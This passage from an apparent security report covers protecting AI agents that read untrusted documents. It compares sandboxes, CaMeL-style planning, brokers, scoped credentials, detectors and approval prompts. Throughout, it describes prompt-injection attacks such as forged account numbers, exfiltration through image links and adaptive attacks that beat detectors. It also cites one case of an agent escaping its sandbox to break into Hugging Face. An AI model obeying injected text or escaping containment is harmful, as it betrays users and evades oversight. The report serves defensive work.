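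The page-loading figures in the table predate the WebAssembly version and come from Native Client, an older technology. Running the same libraries in separate processes used 18 percent more memory, a smaller increase than with Native Client, but slowed page loads by 13 percent. In a smaller test that is closer to file conversion, Narayan and colleagues isolated the library that converts Markdown in the Apache web server. The slowest responses took about 4 milliseconds longer, and the server handled 27 percent fewer requests per second. The lower capacity would matter to a busy conversion service but not to a bookkeeper.

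Mozilla extended RLBox to all of Firefox's supported platforms in December 2021, as it announced in *WebAssembly and Back Again*. Mozilla's current documentation, *RLBox sandboxing*, lists six isolated libraries, including an XML parser and a font decoder but not the JPEG and PNG decoders from the 2020 tests. If Firefox is built without the WebAssembly option, these libraries run without isolation, although the surrounding code looks the same.

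#### A second kernel layer

Dangerzone turns suspicious documents into safe PDFs by converting each page to pixels inside a sandbox. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone receives favorable audit* calls the result a "virtual photocopy". The tool is aimed at journalists. *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot, 2024) points out that they can't follow the usual advice to avoid strangers' attachments.

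Dangerzone's containers originally had direct access to the Linux kernel. Since version 0.7.0, gVisor has handled their system calls instead. gVisor is written in Go, a memory-safe language, and supports far fewer features than Linux, which gives an attacker less code to exploit. Dangerzone's *gVisor integration* notes that the container holds no secrets. The developers also turned off a faster way of reading files because it required a system call for opening them, and they didn't want the conversion process to open any files.

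The 200-millisecond figure for gVisor comes from a rough comparison by Wang and Zheng, whose own speed tests covered only Sandlock and Docker. A service can avoid some of the delay by saving a ready-to-use sandbox and restoring it for each document, which would also give each document a clean sandbox. In tests by gVisor's developers, restoring a sandbox with 2 GiB of memory took 71 milliseconds when the saved copy was already in the computer's memory and 939 milliseconds when it was on a slow disk.

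Pixels are a particularly safe form of output because the receiving program only needs to check the dimensions and the amount of data. Converting a page to pixels removes hidden text, but an agent reading the image can still see any visible instructions.

#### MicroVMs

A microVM gives each sandbox its own small Linux kernel, so a hostile program has to get through the software that runs the virtual machine before it can attack the host. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, October 2026) describes a free microVM sandbox that runs the coding agent Claude Code on a Mac.

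SideKernel's boundary is strong in principle, but the user can pass a lot through it. SideKernel automatically gives the virtual machine access to the folder where the user starts the agent, so a compromised program can read, change or delete anything in that folder. It also exposes on the Mac any network port that a program opens inside the virtual machine, so a hostile program could offer a malicious service there. A switch blocks all outside connections except those to Anthropic's model, but users can't yet add other sites to the exceptions.

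A small proxy outside SideKernel's virtual machine adds Claude's login details to each request for the model, so the agent doesn't have to hold them. A compromised program inside the virtual machine could not copy the login details, although it might still be able to send requests through the proxy. OpenSSH's broker protects its signing key in much the same way. SideKernel doesn't yet extend this protection to other passwords and keys.

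SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes, a closed-source competitor, each passed 19 of 23 tests. Prasakis designed and ran the tests alone, and they covered useful features, not security or speed. SideKernel has not had a formal security review. The 100-millisecond figure in the table is Wang and Zheng's rough number for Firecracker, a microVM that Amazon uses to run customers' code.

#### Choosing between them

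For file conversion, start-up time is rarely a good reason to choose a weaker boundary. Sandlock would add about half a second to a batch of 100 invoices, and gVisor about 20 seconds. The agent will probably spend longer than that waiting for the language model, since Wang and Zheng estimate that each call takes 0.1 to 10 seconds.

An office that converts its own suppliers' invoices would already gain a lot from restricting the converter's system calls and file access. A public service that accepts files from anyone has better reason to run a second kernel, because one kernel flaw could otherwise expose every customer's documents. Even strong boundaries can fail. Prasakis cites a case from July 2026 in which an OpenAI agent exploited a chain of flaws to escape its sandbox, reached the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A boundary around a converter has to withstand attackers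 who can use similar models to find such flaws.

### How many people run agents in a sandbox?

Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Of these agent users, 26 (38 percent) were using a sandbox, 7 (10 percent) had stopped, and 35 (51 percent) had never used one. Most of those 35 had not considered it. Eleven didn't know of a good option, and nine thought the benefit was not worth the effort.

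About 62 percent of these users therefore had no separate sandbox when they answered, but some may have had other protection. Seven of those who had never used a separate sandbox said the one built into their coding agent was enough. If all seven had it turned on, the share without any sandbox would be about half.

The survey is too small and informal to give a reliable figure for users in general. Prasakis recruited people through personal contacts, a startup community in Zurich and Georgia Tech. A third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis expects the true share of sandbox users to be considerably lower. Prasakis asked about sandboxes for the whole agent, so the survey doesn't measure how many people isolate their converters.

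The 33 current and former sandbox users complained mainly about setting up their tools again, getting network connections to work and sharing files. A worker that only converts documents avoids most of these problems, because it needs no personal settings or network access and needs only one file at a time. An agent's developer can also build the worker in, so that protection doesn't depend on users thinking about sandboxes.

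### What a sandbox around the whole agent misses

A sandbox around the whole agent protects the rest of the computer, but it doesn't protect the agent from its own parser. Suppose the bookkeeper runs the agent and its converter in one sandbox, with 300 shared files, the mail login, the key for the language model, and connections to three approved servers (all numbers here are invented). A hostile invoice that takes over the converter can reach all of them. That is much less than 20,000 files and the whole internet, but the mail login may give access to all 9,000 emails, and the attacker can send them out through the mail server.

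*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) reports a similar weakness in four general-purpose agents. All four checked file access with the same privileges they used to process input, instead of leaving the check to a separate broker. They also put trusted and untrusted text into the same model context.

NemoClaw, one of the four, runs another, OpenClaw, inside a sandbox. All 16 of the researchers' attacks succeeded against OpenClaw without the sandbox, and 11 succeeded against NemoClaw. The sandbox stopped attempts to overwrite the agent's program and to steal stored credentials. It stopped none of the five attacks that tested the separation between users and tools within the agent, including one in which a user obtained another user's data. The attacks used messages and malicious add-ons rather than hostile documents, so they are only indirect evidence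 about parsers.

#### Helpers outside the sandbox

A sandbox also fails if the agent can call a helper that runs outside it. IronClaw, another agent that Pirch and colleagues tested, runs tools in a WebAssembly sandbox when it calls them directly, but not when it calls them through an MCP server. A developer can easily overlook this difference because the same converter may be available both ways.

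*From Translation to Superset* (Wang and Sengupta, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's coding agent Codex that runs shell commands in a sandbox, which is read-only by default, and delegates MCP tools to separate servers. A script the model writes to extract an invoice's text runs in the sandbox, but a MarkItDown server doing the same job runs with its own permissions, which may include access to a payroll spreadsheet. An administrator therefore has to list every program that can open a file for the agent and find out where each one runs.

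#### False or hostile text

A compromised parser process can return any text, even if it is perfectly confined. Narayan and colleagues argue that a compromised image decoder could at worst change how pictures look, which is a minor problem in a browser. But if an agent pays invoices, an attacker may only need to change an account number to redirect a payment.

Taking over the converter adds little to this danger if the worker reads only one file, since the supplier could have typed the false number into the invoice. But it does make some checks less reliable. For example, software that searches a document for hidden text can't rely on a compromised extractor's output, so it needs to examine the original in a separate worker. Wang and Zheng acknowledge the same limit in Sandlock, which controls what each process can do but not what it writes into the pipe.

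### Rewriting parsers and removing formats

Rewriting a parser in a memory-safe language prevents most memory corruption. Goldberg and colleagues thought this was too much work in 1996. More than 20 years later, Eric Rescorla, then Firefox's chief technology officer, still expected to live with such flaws "for quite some time", according to the slides for *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*.

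AI has since made rewriting large programs more practical. Wang and Sengupta used a language model to translate Codex's command-line program from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python. The Python version solved 74 percent of one set of programming tasks and 43 percent of another, compared with 70 percent and 48 percent for the original.

This evidence is only a partial guide to rewriting parsers, because Rust and Python are both memory-safe and the tests measured usefulness, not security. The tests also exposed errors that thousands of smaller automated checks had missed. A rewritten parser may have similarly subtle errors, such as reading an ambiguous file differently from the old one, which could change what the agent sees.

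Memory safety also would not have prevented the flaws in Ghostscript's pipe checks or LibreOffice's links. IronClaw's core is written in Rust, but seven of the attacks in Pirch and colleagues' tests still succeeded against it. They point out that memory-safe code doesn't prevent prompt injection or stop a program from authorising the wrong action. Isolation limits the damage from all these errors, so a rewritten parser should still run in a worker.

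Disabling unneeded formats takes much less work than isolating the parser. An office that receives only PDFs, Word documents and spreadsheets has no reason to keep the rest of Apache Tika's thousand file types enabled. Narayan and colleagues note that browsers keep rarely used media formats for compatibility and that the libraries that handle them often contain bugs. If several parsers share one sandbox, an attacker can choose the weakest. In ImageMagick, policy.xml can limit that choice to the formats the office needs.

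Disabling some formats doesn't protect the formats that remain, as the attack on OpenAI's forum through an ordinary photo decoder showed. But it is a sensible first step because it usually takes only a settings change and doesn't slow anything down. Isolating the remaining parsers should come next, because it also limits the damage from undiscovered flaws. Rewriting makes most sense for the few parsers that handle strangers' files every day. The others can stay in C, isolated, while that work continues.

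## Which designs stop an agent from lending its authority to a file's author?

Even a perfectly confined converter will pass on an instruction in a supplier's invoice to an agent that may be able to send mail, open folders and pay bills. The most effective designs keep the invoice's text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions, and use ordinary software to check which file, recipient or account each action involves. Agents built this way complete fewer tasks, and none of these designs can verify a supplier's new account number from the invoice alone.

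### One model plans and another reads

The idea goes back to the software developer who gave prompt injection its name. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and carries values between the models. A request to summarise the invoice would go like this:

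1. The controller gives the bookkeeper's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks the controller to convert the invoice and store the text under a label, such as VAR1.
3. The controller runs the converter and stores the text without showing it to the privileged model.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
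5. The privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2 to the bookkeeper.

The privileged model receives only the labels. If the invoice contains an instruction to fetch the payroll spreadsheet, only the quarantined model reads the instruction, and that model can't fetch anything.

The controller may show the privileged model an answer from the quarantined model only if it can verify that answer, for example by checking it against a few fixed categories. Willison also describes a stricter design for collecting a month's invoices, in which a separate model reads each file and may answer only yes or no. A hostile file could be wrongly included, but it could not affect how the agent handles other files.

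Willison called the two-model proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. A hostile summary could also persuade the user to copy private data into a website.

The quarantined model can also return a false value that the plan then uses. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally analyses an example in which the quarantined model reads an email and the user's private notes, then drafts a reply. An injected instruction can make the model quote the notes in the reply. When the plan sends the reply, it leaks the private notes without any extra tool call.

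### CaMeL follows the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes CaMeL, a system that tracks such values. In the paper's example, which Willison (2025) repeats in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Someone who can add text to the notes may be able to change the address that the quarantined model returns.

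In CaMeL, the planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python before any outside text arrives. A special interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source. A value derived from the invoice inherits the invoice's tag. Debenedetti and colleagues call these tags capabilities, though they are not capabilities in Hardy's sense.

If the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the invoice, the program might have three steps.

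| Step | Source of the values | Check before the step runs |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the invoice to text | The bookkeeper chose the file | None |
| Ask the quarantined model for the amount and account number | The supplier wrote the text | None, because this model has no tools |
| Pay the amount to the account | Both values derive from the supplier's text | Is the account on a trusted list? If not, ask the bookkeeper |

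Ordinary software makes the last check, so the wording of the invoice can't influence it. The program has no step for opening the payroll spreadsheet, and the supplier's text can't add one. The design also improves privacy because the company that runs the planning model never receives the invoice. A smaller quarantined model could run on the bookkeeper's own computer.

But somebody has to write and maintain the policies. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden and say CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can manage such policies.

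CaMeL and the two-model design address only attacks that go through the model. A malformed file can still take over the converter before either model receives any text, so the converter also needs its own sandbox.

### What later tests of CaMeL found

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, travel and office tasks while reading text that contains planted instructions. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested ten defences on AgentDojo tasks, using attacks that adapt to the defence. CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced completed tasks the most when there was no attack. The drop on those four models was considerable, since two of the other defences cut completed tasks by a quarter to a half.

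One drawback of planning before reading is that the planning model must write code to handle a tool's output without having seen any, so it needs an exact description of the output's format. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the standard tool descriptions in AgentDojo lack this information, which CaMeL needs to complete a reasonable share of tasks. Developers can add it once for each set of tools.

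Documents that change what the agent needs to do are a harder problem. If the invoice refers to a corrected version in a later email, a plan made in advance has no step for finding it. *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that such a plan can't use information discovered along the way unless the system allows replanning or limited feedback. Either gives the document's author a little influence again.

Tests have also confirmed that a fixed plan does not protect the values in it. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated a house with an electronic front door. The owner asked the agent to give a daughter access, using an ID from a recent message. CaMeL produced the correct plan and followed it. But an attacker's text in the message had replaced the daughter's ID with another, so the agent gave the wrong person access.

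*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested false data more broadly. Its attacks disguise text as information that an agent normally trusts, such as a message sender's name. With no defence, the attacks succeeded in 49.1 percent of cases. CaMeL reduced this to 25.0 percent without policies, 23.1 percent with its normal policies, and zero in its strict mode.

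Strict mode also tracks how untrusted data affects which steps run. Suppose a plan tells the agent to email the finance director if an invoice is overdue. The email may contain nothing from the supplier, but the supplier can still influence whether the agent sends it by giving a false due date. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that tags that follow only the data are not enough for every plan of this kind. Strict mode should solve this problem, although the proofs don't cover it.

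### A file's name and the file itself

MarkItDown opens any file path or web address an agent gives it. Restricting it to approved paths and addresses would help, but an approved path may still lead to a different file. For example, invoice.docx could be a symbolic link, which redirects programs to another file, such as the payroll spreadsheet. The operating system also looks up a path each time a program uses it, so if another program changes a folder after the check, the converter can open a different file from the one that was checked. Web addresses have the same weakness because a page can redirect to another server.

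The broker can avoid this by handing the converter an open file, because the file descriptor keeps referring to the same file even if the name later points to a different one. For a web page, the broker can fetch the page itself and pass the contents to the converter.

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes ZTAC, a system built on the same principle. ZTAC puts a coding agent in a sandbox where it can't read the user's files, start programs or open network connections. The agent must ask a broker for any of these, and the broker identifies the file, program or server the request refers to before deciding whether to allow it. To read a file, the broker follows the path one folder at a time, refuses any link that has appeared since the check, and confirms that it has reached the file it approved.

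Commey assumes that the attacker controls the model and all code inside the agent's sandbox, and may have planted files in the project beforehand. Commey also assumes that the broker, the operating system and the person who approves requests can be trusted. The tests used scripted attacks, 74 in all, because they were meant to measure what a fully compromised agent could do, not how often injected text compromises one. They also measured how much ordinary work the agent could still do.

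| Protection | Attacks that succeeded, of 74 | Attacks held for a person's approval | Ordinary operations completed, of 46 | Longer workflows completed, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| List of allowed tools | 66 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Tool list and a sandbox for commands | 56 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| ZTAC's broker, with no sandbox around the agent | 12 | 13 | 43 | 4 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 43 | 4 |

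The ten extra attacks that succeeded without the agent's sandbox bypassed the broker. The two that succeeded against the full system hid a secret in traffic to a server that the agent was allowed to contact. In replays of ten publicly disclosed incidents, ZTAC blocked seven and held three for approval, while the tool list alone stopped none.

A request that did no work took 4 milliseconds, and programs took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer with ZTAC. Three of the seven workflows failed, which is a bigger drawback than the delays. They failed because ZTAC stops programs from starting other programs, protects certain settings files and doesn't support one way of saving changes.

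Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC while building the tests, and seven came from confusing a name with the object it referred to. In one, a person approved reading a harmless file, but the approval recorded only the name the agent had asked for. The agent could redirect that name to a secret file and reuse the approval. ZTAC now ties each approval to the actual file, accepts it only once, and rejects it after ten minutes. Commey kept making these errors while trying to eliminate them, so an agent's developer should expect to find some too. Only Commey tested ZTAC, on one small project on a Mac.

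ZTAC limits the damage on both routes, but it was designed for programming, not office work. A hostile invoice that took over the converter could not reach the network, start Ghostscript or read files outside the agent's folder. It could still read most of the other files in that folder, because ZTAC doesn't hand each program a single open file. A coerced agent could also read an ordinary payroll spreadsheet there, because ZTAC's default rules protect passwords and keys but not files like that. The broker-and-worker design for converting one document restricts file access more tightly.

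### Perplexity blocks its agent from local files

A cruder solution is to remove a kind of access altogether. Perplexity, an AI search company, did this for Comet, its web browser with a built-in agent. On 22 October 2025, the security company Zenity reported that text in a calendar invitation could make the agent open private files on the user's computer and send the contents to an outside website. According to Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, the user only had to ask Comet to accept the meeting. Any browser can open local files, but normally only when the user chooses to.

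Perplexity rated the problem critical. Its fix, made in the browser's code, blocks the agent from opening local files, so no prompt can make the agent open them. Users can still open the files themselves. Perplexity also made the agent ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions. Zenity considers this a softer protection because the decision still depends partly on the model.

The first version of the block, released on 23 January 2026, stopped the attack Zenity had reported. Four days later, Zenity told Perplexity that the agent could still reach local files through another form of address. Perplexity issued a second patch on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed two days later that it worked. Ghostscript's checks had failed in a similar way when documents referred to pipes in a form the developers had not anticipated.

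The block stops Comet's agent from reaching files on the user's disk, even when an attack goes unrecognised. It also stops the agent from helping with documents saved there. The agent can still act on websites where the user is logged in, and these may hold more private information than the disk does.

### Rules that follow a chain of tools

Computer owners normally decide who may use their files. Under mandatory access control, an administrator instead sets rules that users and their programs can't override. Ji and colleagues adapted this approach in SEAgent, a monitor that considers what the agent has already read when it checks each tool call.

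In SEAgent, each tool has fixed labels that show whether it works on the local machine or on outside systems, how sensitive its actions are, and whether it returns private or unfiltered material. While the agent handles a request, SEAgent builds a graph of the information passing between tools. Before another tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph against its rules and allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

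One sample rule blocks a moderately or highly sensitive change if the agent has read unfiltered outside material during the same request. Another stops the agent from sending email after using a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data. With suitable labels, these rules could stop the agent from emailing the payroll figures, however persuasive the invoice's text was. In tests on two benchmarks, no attack succeeded, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without protection.

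The rules handle the invoice case less well than those results suggest. If the invoice arrived by email, the first rule would probably also refuse a payment the bookkeeper had asked for, because paying is a sensitive action based on outside material. If the invoice was already in the shared folder, the same rule might not apply, because the tool that read it would be labeled local even though a stranger wrote the file. SEAgent allows any call that no rule covers, so an administrator would have to label the files as well as the tools, or treat every converter's output as outside material.

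SEAgent protects against attacks that go through the model and assumes that the tools themselves work correctly. If a file takes over the converter, the attacker could use the converter's permissions without making a tool call for SEAgent to check.

### Permissions that last for one task

An agent often has a long-lived credential that covers everything its user can do. A safer agent would receive a credential for the current task only. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) tests a broker that issues such credentials. If one agent passes part of a task to another, the broker issues a new credential with the same permissions or fewer. The credential expires soon and works only for the program that received it. The broker checks it at every tool call, without involving the model.

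In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised assistant with an ordinary credential could perform all 8,100 actions in the environment. With the broker's credentials, it could perform 1.5 on average. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds. These results show that the mechanism works when each task's permissions are already known, but working out those permissions is harder. Dantuluri and Sundi both work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

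Task credentials help with mail, accounting and cloud services, which can check them, but not with a local converter that opens files under the user's account without checking for a credential. MCP's authorization rules, as revised in July 2026, provide short-lived credentials that are valid for only one server, but they don't require narrower permissions each time one agent delegates to another.

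Before any tool runs, a system called Progent uses the user's request to determine which tools the agent may call and what values it may pass to them. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Progent lowered the share of completed tasks by at most seven percentage points, much less than CaMeL did.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that such permissions can go wrong in a long session. When a conversation nears the model's context limit, the agent's software asks a model to summarise the earlier part. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in Claude Code and Codex, and the software inserted every one as a message from the user. If Progent derives permissions from such a message, it may treat a document's contents in the summary as the user's wishes.

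In one test, the user gave an account number for the rent, and an attacker's notice gave a different one. After the summary, Progent's new permissions allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91 percent of cases when one model wrote them and 59 percent when another did. Permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed it.

Fei and colleagues therefore keep an authenticated copy of everything the user typed and derive the permissions from it, while the agent works from the summary. No attack succeeded in 40 tests of this design. An attacker may still be able to damage the records and make the system refuse a legitimate action, but should not be able to add permissions.

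Limiting the agent to the permissions from the first request would also have avoided the problem, but the agent then completed 12 percent of later tasks, compared with 68 percent when it got new permissions for each request.

### Limits on outgoing connections

Allowing the agent and the converter to connect only to approved servers limits theft on both routes, because it makes stolen files harder to send to an attacker. It doesn't prevent false payments or the deletion of local files.

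The restriction has to cover every channel through which data can leave. Willison pointed out in 2023 that an assistant can leak private data by displaying an image from an attacker's server, because the address used to fetch the image can contain the data. A link can leak data the same way once the user clicks it. Pirch and colleagues found that only one of their four agents, NemoClaw, blocked requests to arbitrary web pages, and all four could still send messages to people the user had not approved.

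An approved server can also carry stolen data, as the two successful attacks on ZTAC showed. The bookkeeper's agent has to use the mail server, and the supplier is a legitimate recipient, so a list of approved servers would not stop the agent from attaching payroll figures to a reply. Commey suggests tracking data from sensitive files to outgoing messages, or never giving one agent both sensitive data and a way to send it out. For the bookkeeper, the second option could mean using one agent to read invoices and another, with no access to incoming documents, to work on the payroll.

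### Detectors under adaptive attack

A detector scans for injected text and removes what it finds before the agent reads the input. It is easy to install and requires no change to the agent's permissions, but its test results can be misleading. Many tests use a fixed set of attacks, whereas a real attacker can try again with different wording.

Ma and colleagues measured the difference with an automated attacker. Its only feedback was whether an attempt had succeeded, and it had six rounds to improve. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against an agent using GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model.

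| Detector | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

Any detector appears more effective when the model itself is more resistant to attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, adaptive attacks got past PIGuard in 4.6 percent of cases. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attacks succeeded in 0.3 percent of cases even without a defence. Only PIGuard and ProtectAI cut completed tasks by a quarter to a half, because they also removed harmless text that the agent needed.

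Attacks succeeded more often when the user left more of the action to the document. With PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3 percent of the time when the user specified the whole action, and 54.2 percent when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. The attacker's text doesn't need to look like an instruction if the user has already asked the agent to follow the document. A request to pay an invoice falls between these two, since the user chooses the action but the file supplies the details.

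Choi and colleagues also tested adding random codes to the labels in structured data to help models recognise forged data. An attacker can't imitate the labels without guessing the codes. On one common data format, this reduced the attack success rate from 31–43 percent to 3 percent or less. The method can't protect Markdown, the format MarkItDown produces, because Markdown has no such labels.

Detectors may still be worth using as an extra layer, since they stop careless attacks. But a more careful attack can get past them and manipulate the model, and they do nothing to stop a file that takes over the converter.

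### What can a person usefully approve?

The usual alternative is to ask the user before each sensitive action. Users tire of these requests, as Willison predicted in 2023, and the requests can also mislead them. Commey cites a case in which six coding assistants wrote to a file through a symbolic link while their approval windows showed only the link's name. In Choi and colleagues' tests, three coding agents asked for approval as intended, but the explanations they showed the user relied on the attacker's forged data. In one version of the attack on Comet, the browser warned the user after the file's contents had been sent out.

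Approval works better when ordinary software describes the action and asks rarely. ZTAC needed eight approvals for 46 operations, and each request named the actual file the agent would use. A person may still approve something harmful, and Commey did not test how accurate people were or how quickly they tired.

For a payment, the approval window should show a fact that the bookkeeper can check without relying on the agent's summary of the invoice. A warning that the account number differs from the one used last month is more useful than a question about whether to continue. Approval can't help when a file takes over the converter directly, because the attack bypasses the approval step.

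### A forged account number

A changed account number gives a detector no instruction to find and leaves the agent's plan intact. Fei and colleagues proved a limit on what any check can do if it sees only the text and not who wrote it:

p(genuine) − p(forged) ≤ d.

Here p(genuine) is the probability that the system allows payment to the account on a genuine invoice, and p(forged) is the same probability for a forged one. The distance d measures how much the text of forged invoices differs statistically from that of genuine ones. It is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. If a forger imitates the supplier's invoices perfectly, d is 0, and a system that pays 95 percent of genuine invoices also pays 95 percent of forged ones. A better model can't overcome this limit because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

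The system therefore needs evidence from outside the invoice. The bookkeeper's accounting software probably already has the supplier's account number, and a CaMeL policy or a task credential could permit payment to that account only. This would also protect against a compromised converter, since the agent would no longer use the number the converter returned. If a supplier really has changed banks, the bookkeeper would have to confirm the change another way, such as by calling a phone number already on file.
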